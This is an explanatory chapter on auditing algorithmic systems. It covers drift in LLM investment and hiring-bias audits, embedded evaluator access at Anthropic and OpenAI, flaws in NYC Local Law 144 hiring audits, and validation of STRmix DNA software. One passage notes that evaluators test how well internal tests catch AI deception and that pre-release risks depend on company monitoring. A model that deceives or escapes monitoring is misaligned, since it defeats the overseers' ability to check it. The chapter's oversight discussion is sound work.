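Facchini therefore also analysed the average amount across all founders, counting a rejection as zero, and made two changes to the statistical tests. With the planned outcome, the preference was significant in 34 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, or 33 under a stricter test. With the new analysis, it was significant in 33. The results agree, so the departure from the plan is not suspicious, but readers can tell this only because the published paper gives both sets of results.

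The plan has weaknesses as evidence. It was a dated document on the author's own computer, not an entry in a public register, so readers have to trust the author about its date. It also covers only that part of the study, and Facchini discloses that the hypotheses for the rest took their current form after the data had been collected. A reviewer should give more weight to a plan that someone other than the auditor has dated and stored.

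A plan can also lock in a bad choice, such as the median cut-off that hid a gap between groups in an earlier example. For choices with no clear right answer, the auditor can run every reasonable combination and publish all the results. Three ways to group applicants, two rules for exclusions and two cut-offs give only twelve analyses. If eleven of the twelve ratios are below 0.8, the finding does not depend on the auditor's preferences. If only six are, the auditor should report that the data do not settle the question.

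### When an audit result expires

Even a sound result describes the system only as it was on the day of the audit. This matters most for language models that a company rents from a provider, because the provider can change the model without the company doing anything.

Facchini ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 queries in total. In each run, a model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed, giving 216 founder profiles with 25 queries each. Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years.

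The table lists four of the nine effects Facchini measured for GPT-4.1. Each is a difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation.

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
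| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of all nine effects found that the pattern had changed over the year (*p* = 0.005). No single effect changed significantly in a test that corrected for nine comparisons and treated the 36 founder names as the units of analysis. An auditor can therefore say that the 2025 results no longer describe the model, but not which effects changed.

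The October round served as a rerun baseline. The preference for elite universities fell by 0.10 over the year and moved by only 0.01 in the next five weeks. The effect of being a woman moved as much in those five weeks as in the year, so the change over the year may be noise. One repeat is a weak baseline, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 on the elite measure in the same five weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Several repeats close together would have shown how much of these changes was ordinary variation.

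Facchini cannot say why GPT-4.1 changed. OpenAI might have altered how it runs the model or served a different model under the same name, and the 2025 data do not record which model answered.

Replacing a model can shift a bias to an outcome that the old metric doesn't measure. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave elite founders €30,435 more on average than others, and its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the average amount would report a large improvement.

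Even the direction of a bias can change over several generations of models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models decide whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white applicants. Seven favoured Black applicants by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, but those gaps were not significant after a correction for fourteen tests. The other four had no clear gap.

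The white-favouring end of this trend is based on a single model, so it is weak evidence about 2023 models in general. The later results are stronger because they come from eight developers. Gao and colleagues used one short prompt, and a realistic prompt might produce different gaps. Still, an employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to a newer model and kept its old audit could be watching for discrimination against the wrong group.

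### What to record and when to audit again

An auditor who wants others to repeat the audit must first identify the system by more than its product name, because a company can change the model behind a name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. From May 2024, DeepSeek used one name for several models in succession. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents.

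Companies that resell access to models add another source of doubt. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten such services in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* and found that some silently substituted one model for another.

| What to record | Why a later auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The model version requested, the version named in each response, and the service that supplied it | To tell a change in the model from a change of model |
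| The date and time of every query | To match results with the provider's announcements |
| Settings such as randomness, reasoning effort and standing instructions | Because a default setting can change between versions |
| The exact prompts and test cases, with a digital fingerprint of the files | To show that the test itself did not change |
| The code, software versions, random seeds and exclusion rules | To rerun or reanalyse the audit |
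| Every raw response | To score the old answers again if the scoring had a fault |

Some changes should trigger a new audit immediately: a new model version, a redirected name, or a change to the instructions, filters or cut-off. For a hiring tool, so should a new kind of job or a marked shift in who applies. A retirement notice should also trigger one, because the replacement needs an audit before it takes over. The notice may be short. Facchini found that stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model that should have had six under their own policies.

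Other changes come without any announcement, so the auditor also needs a routine check. Suppose an auditor runs a fixed set of prompts five times on the day of the audit, and the gap between two groups varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If nothing changes, a single later run should fall within

2.78 × 1.5 × √(1 + 1/5) = 4.6 points

of the original average 95% of the time. (The 2.78 allows for having only five runs.) A larger move should trigger a full audit. It should not count as a finding, because a check every month will sometimes raise a false alarm. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar trigger for drift in behaviour, alongside triggers for new capabilities and changed components.

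A fixed date, such as New York's yearly deadline, is still useful as a backstop. But under a yearly deadline alone, Facchini's 2025 results would have counted as current for a year in which providers withdrew three of the four models.

### What a second auditor needs

A second auditor who starts from scratch can find faults in the first auditor's data that reanalyzing that data would not reveal. Bommasani and colleagues did this when they tested pymetrics's models on the actual applicants.

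Two honest audits of the same tool will rarely agree exactly. Suppose the first auditor finds that a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the second finds 50 and 46. The impact ratios are 0.80 and 0.92. Chance alone could explain this difference, because with samples this small, the gaps the two audits find between men's and women's rates can differ by up to about 20 percentage points. The reviewer should compare the confidence intervals before looking for a mistake.

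The second auditor needs access to the same system and the freedom to publish a different answer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audits in fields such as finance and environmental protection and concluded that auditors also need to be selected and paid independently. In one of its examples, the hiring company HireVue controlled the publication of an outside audit of the company. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, and they want legal protection for tests in the public interest.

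Auditors of the most advanced models need access to more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that these risks depend on the company's own monitoring, which an outsider with only query access cannot see. Apollo tests AI systems for a living and would benefit from wider access, but its argument is sound for claims about how a company manages risk. An audit of a hiring tool's decisions usually needs much less access.

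Two developers let outside evaluators into their offices in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

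METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much of the assessment they are taking on trust, but they cannot check that part.

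METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's project is a review of OpenAI's own audits. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment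 Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Many safety researchers think these terms fall far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A narrow scope limits what assessors can find, though what they do find may still be correct. Readers should check whether the assessment states what the assessors asked to see and did not get, what the company removed, and who paid for the work. If the company forbids the assessors to disclose these details, a clean result is worth much less.

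## Two sets of published audits under review: hiring tools in New York and DNA software

Readers can apply many of these checks to a published audit without access to the system. Two groups of researchers have done this systematically, one with bias audits of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144 and the other with laboratories' tests of software that interprets DNA. Both found that an audit could meet the formal requirements and still be weak evidence.

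### What Local Law 144 requires

The city enacted the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, issued final rules in April 2023 after two rounds of public comment and two delays, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Enforcement began that July.

Employers may not use an automated tool to assess applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in New York City ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a gap between groups at the employer's real cut-off.

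Local Law 144 sets no passing score. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, states that the law requires no specific action even if the results suggest a disparate impact. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4, keep using the tool and still comply with the law. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, including the city's, which the Commission on Human Rights enforces rather than DCWP. A vendor that says its tool "passed" a Local Law 144 audit is therefore using a standard that does not come from the law.

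According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law also applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so when an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

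### How researchers found the audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public list that they know of, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Eleven auditors produced them, and 31 organisations posted them.

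They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it. But the 116 audits come from the minority of employers who published any, and they may not resemble the audits that other employers would have produced.

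Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier version. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a copy. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has argued publicly for more meaningful audits. But they released their data and code, so readers can check the counts.

### What the audits claimed and measured

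Several auditors, vendors and employers claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when group labels were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Readers learn little from a pass, since the auditor may never fail a tool, or employers may drop tools that fail and so have no audit to publish.

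The impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one, so it should never be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio that was. DCI Consulting Group did most of these audits, on tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI's reports describe a way of aggregating data in which the comparison group is not always the most selected one. Another audit seems to have used as its comparison group the most selected group among those that made up more than 2% of the data.

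Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 white applicants, 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 12 of 15 Native Hawaiian applicants.

| Group | Selection rate | Ratio to the most selected group | Ratio to the most selected large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Black | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Native Hawaiian | 80% | 1.00 | 1.60 |

An auditor has good reason not to use a group of 15 people as the benchmark. But that choice raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.50 to 0.80, so the auditor should disclose it. A reader who sees a ratio above 1 should recalculate the others.

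For two of the tools, being selected was a bad outcome. One was HackerRank's plagiarism detector. If such a tool flags 10% of men and 5% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.5, and a careless reader would conclude that the tool is biased against women. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of ratios.

### Whose data the auditors used

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real use of the tool, and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had no clear connection to the tool. In at least one case, the auditor generated the scores of fake applicants with a random number function. If an auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, the impact ratios will average about 1 whatever the real tool does. Random scores would be a sensible known-answer test of the auditor's code, but they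 don't measure how the tool treats applicants. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Historical data had a different problem, because the law lets an auditor pool data from many employers, including employers that hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If it contributed 200 of 50,000 applications, its own results could be terrible without visibly changing the pooled ratio. The pymetrics data showed how much pooling can obscure. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading.

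Pooling probably also explains why identical results appeared under different employers' names. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" and looked for them by finding entries with the same tool, group and number of applications, and generally the same impact ratio and dates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. All the duplicates came from audits by DCI. Readers may mistake one clean result published by four employers for four separate pieces of evidence.

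Some duplicates appeared within a single report. In a 2023 audit for Burlington, women of two or more races, unlike other groups in the table, had the same results whether the cut-off was below the top tier or below the middle one. This may not be an error, because the two cut-offs select the same people if nobody in a small group falls in the middle tier. A sentence of explanation from the auditor would have made clear whether that was the reason.

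The law requires only selection rates or scoring rates, so the audits contain no outcome labels and can't compare error rates between groups.

### Missing groups and low ratios

Group labels were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits had far more unlabelled applicants than labelled ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could therefore be below 0.8, or 28% if the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones. These percentages measure how often missing labels prevent a reader from ruling out a low ratio, not the share of tools that discriminate.

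In 53% of the audits, at least one published ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% had a non-white group whose rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The others showed no clear pattern in which group had the lower rate.

The 53% is compatible with an earlier count by Wright and colleagues, who collected 13 distinct audit reports and found that 96% of the 386 ratios in them were above 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so many audits can have at least one low ratio even if few ratios are low overall. If an audit reports 18 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the audit has a 52% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

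Chance can produce many of these low ratios. The law's categories give 14 combinations of race and sex. If each group has 100 applicants and a fair tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of advancing, the lowest ratio will typically be about 0.7. An audit with a low ratio for one small group therefore needs a confidence interval, which the city's guidance does not require. The guidance also lets an auditor use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but it sets no specific requirement for statistical significance.

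### Errors and repeat audits

Some audits contained simple errors. A few listed selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table, and rounding could explain only some of these differences. Readers can quickly check the rates with a calculator to help decide how much to trust the rest of a report.

For 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers also found a report from 2024. In almost all the pairs, both reports had the same auditor and used the same type of data. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so the second audit could hardly have revealed a change in the tool. Without version numbers or similar details, readers also couldn't tell whether a ratio changed because of a new version, a new set of applicants or chance.

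### Which faults broke the law

Only a small part of what Gerchick and colleagues criticised seems to have broken the law. The rough division below comes from comparing their findings with DCWP's guidance.

| Practice | Position under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| The summary omits the number of applicants in each group, or the number with no group label. | Breach |
| The employer does not publish the date it began using the tool, which was missing from 86% of the audits. | Breach, unless the date is elsewhere on its website |
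| The employer uses a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. | Breach |
| The employer relies on pooled data without contributing any. | Breach, except when it first uses the tool |
| The auditor reports ratios above 1. | Contrary to the definition, though auditors interpreted it differently |
| The auditor invents test data. | Allowed if there is too little historical data and the summary explains why and how |
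| The auditor combines different employers and jobs. | Allowed |
| Several employers publish the same results. | Allowed if they share a valid pooled audit |
| The auditor leaves out applicants with no group label. | Allowed, and the auditor may not estimate the labels |
| The auditor leaves out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. | Allowed |
| A ratio is below 0.8. | Allowed |

The most damaging practices are mostly in the lower half of the table. It may be legal for an employer to publish an audit of random scores, even though leaving out a date is illegal.

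Auditors raised similar concerns in interviews by Groves and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues cite. They described serious difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the law left enough room for interpretation that bad actors could pick favourable data.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper. These cases concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,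 a post on DCI's blog.

The 17 violations are only potential, and one company may account for several, so it doesn't follow that more than half of the companies broke the law. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so the difference probably reflects how carefully each team looked. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of companies that had published audits, so this comparison does not cover employers that published none.

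The department had relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then commissioner told the City Council that the department had received few complaints about the law, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed. The small number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants rarely know enough about a tool to suspect a violation. Also, when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

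In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

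The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. More cautiously, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) said only, in August, that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department follows the Comptroller's recommendations. Law firms sell advice on compliance and have a reason to stress the risk, so their predictions are weaker evidence than a list of penalties would be. Stricter enforcement would also leave gaps in the law, because an inspector who checked every rule could still accept an audit built on invented data, as long as the summary explained where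 the data came from.

### How laboratories audit DNA software

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software compares two explanations of a sample:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the DNA data if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed DNA as if the suspect did not. It does not mean the suspect is 1,000 times as likely to be guilty as innocent. The analyst has to enter assumptions, most importantly an estimate of how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio a great deal.

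Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, to establish the kinds of sample for which the laboratory's results are reliable. Some federal judges have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. Another judge treated compliance with ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board, as a reason to admit the evidence.

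*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these laboratory tests as audits and compares five public reports with the standard. All five concern STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Two come from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado's, Palm Beach's and the Maryland State Police's. STRmix's developers say 91 US laboratories use it, so there are probably around a hundred such reports, and the five that are public may not be typical.

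The researchers interpreted each requirement as generously as its wording allowed and concluded that all five audits could count as compliant. An official assessor might be stricter. Only Maryland's report contains a claim of compliance, and three of the reports are older than the standard. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence, which gives them unusual knowledge of laboratory practice but also a professional stake in the debate.

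| What the standard asks | What laboratories did | Why the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the inputs that users choose. | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors when they measured its errors. | Analysts in real cases don't know the true number. In one New York audit, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. |
| Test samples that represent real cases. | Three of the five audits apparently included no mixtures designed to contain relatives' DNA. | Relatives have similar DNA, so false matches are more likely. |
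| Address accuracy. | All five measured accuracy only on samples from one person. | These are among the easiest samples, and the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable. |
| Perform "sufficient" studies. | Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for errors, and New York tested 40. | No report explained why its number was enough. |

Even if the software had made no mistakes on 17 mixtures, its error rate on similar mixtures could still be as high as 16%. With no mistakes on 40 mixtures, the rate could be as high as about 7%.

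### Results that could not fail

The laboratories also seldom said in advance what result would be unacceptable. Their reports stated that ratios for true contributors "should be high" or that repeated runs "remain close". In Maryland's audit, the software wrongly included up to 1.3% of non-contributors and wrongly excluded up to 16% of true contributors. The report concluded that the software had performed "as expected". One New York report stated that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix".

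The laboratories have a partial defence. If an innocent person happens to share many DNA features with a true contributor, the data do fit the explanation that this person contributed, so software that gives a high ratio may have calculated it correctly. But a laboratory can still say beforehand how often this should happen, provided it sets a numerical threshold instead of just calling the ratio "high". If the ratios are right, their average among unrelated people who did not contribute is 1. No more than 1 in 1,000 of those people can then have a ratio of 1,000 or more, because otherwise the average would be above 1. A laboratory that compared 100,000 unrelated non-contributors with its mixtures should therefore expect at most about 100 ratios that high. Finding 500 would be strong evidence of a fault.

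None of the five audits used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. One New York report stated that a trained analyst would notice unintuitive output and rerun the software correctly, but the laboratory had not tested this. Some laboratories treat ratios in a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This catches mild errors, but a false ratio of a million would still go to court.

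It is also unclear who did some of the work. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, a developer of STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. ESR's copyright also appears on the earlier of the two New York reports. Jin and colleagues infer that the developer carried out some or all of these audits. If its staff estimated the numbers of contributors, the results may not show how well the laboratory's own analysts would do.

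The standard's loose wording makes all of this possible. It defines the system as software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst. It lists accuracy and user inputs separately, so a laboratory can cover both without measuring how a wrong input affects accuracy. It instructs laboratories to "address" some matters and "consider" others. It refers to limitations and predetermined specifications but does not require laboratories to write down either. Since three of the audits could comply with the standard before it existed, it probably required little that laboratories were not already doing.

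Laboratories handle different kinds of cases, so there is a reasonable argument for leaving them some freedom, and Jin and colleagues accept it. They want each laboratory to state its own threshold and the range of mixture sizes it tests, so that others can hold it to them. The thresholds and mixture sizes can differ between laboratories.

### Who sets the method, picks the data and checks the result

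| | Hiring tools in New York | DNA software |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the method | The city fixes the metric and the groups. | A standards body lists topics to cover, and the laboratory decides how. |
| Who picks the data | The employer, vendor and auditor, with no rules for test data | The laboratory, and in some cases apparently the developer |
| Who checks the result | A city department, mainly after complaints | A judge, if the evidence comes up at a hearing |
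| What must follow from a bad result | Nothing under this law | The standard does not require any limit on use. |

The city set a strict formula but few rules for the data. The DNA standard requires samples that resemble real cases, but it does not specify how good the results must be. In both systems, the people with the most to gain from a favorable result have a large say in what the rules leave open. Even when the auditor is honest, convenient data and a vague standard of success will tend to produce reassuring results.

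The DNA audits have an advantage in that a defendant's lawyer has a strong reason to look for faults. A rejected applicant seldom knows that a tool was involved, let alone which audit covers it. Employers' tests may face closer scrutiny in Connecticut. A new state law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their use of such tools but does not require bias audits. However, courts may consider evidence of bias testing in a discrimination case, according to Cunningham and Witt. The claimant will then have a reason to examine how the employer tested the tool.

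Even a motivated critic needs access to material to examine. Gerchick and colleagues want a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a rule against deleting old versions. The New York hiring audits are already easier to check than the DNA reports in one respect, because most of them list the counts a reader needs to recalculate the ratios. The DNA reports often describe their samples only as "varying" in the amounts and proportions of DNA. One New York DNA report plots the ratios for people who did not contribute to the sample, and the plots show several false positives, but the report does not give the exact values.
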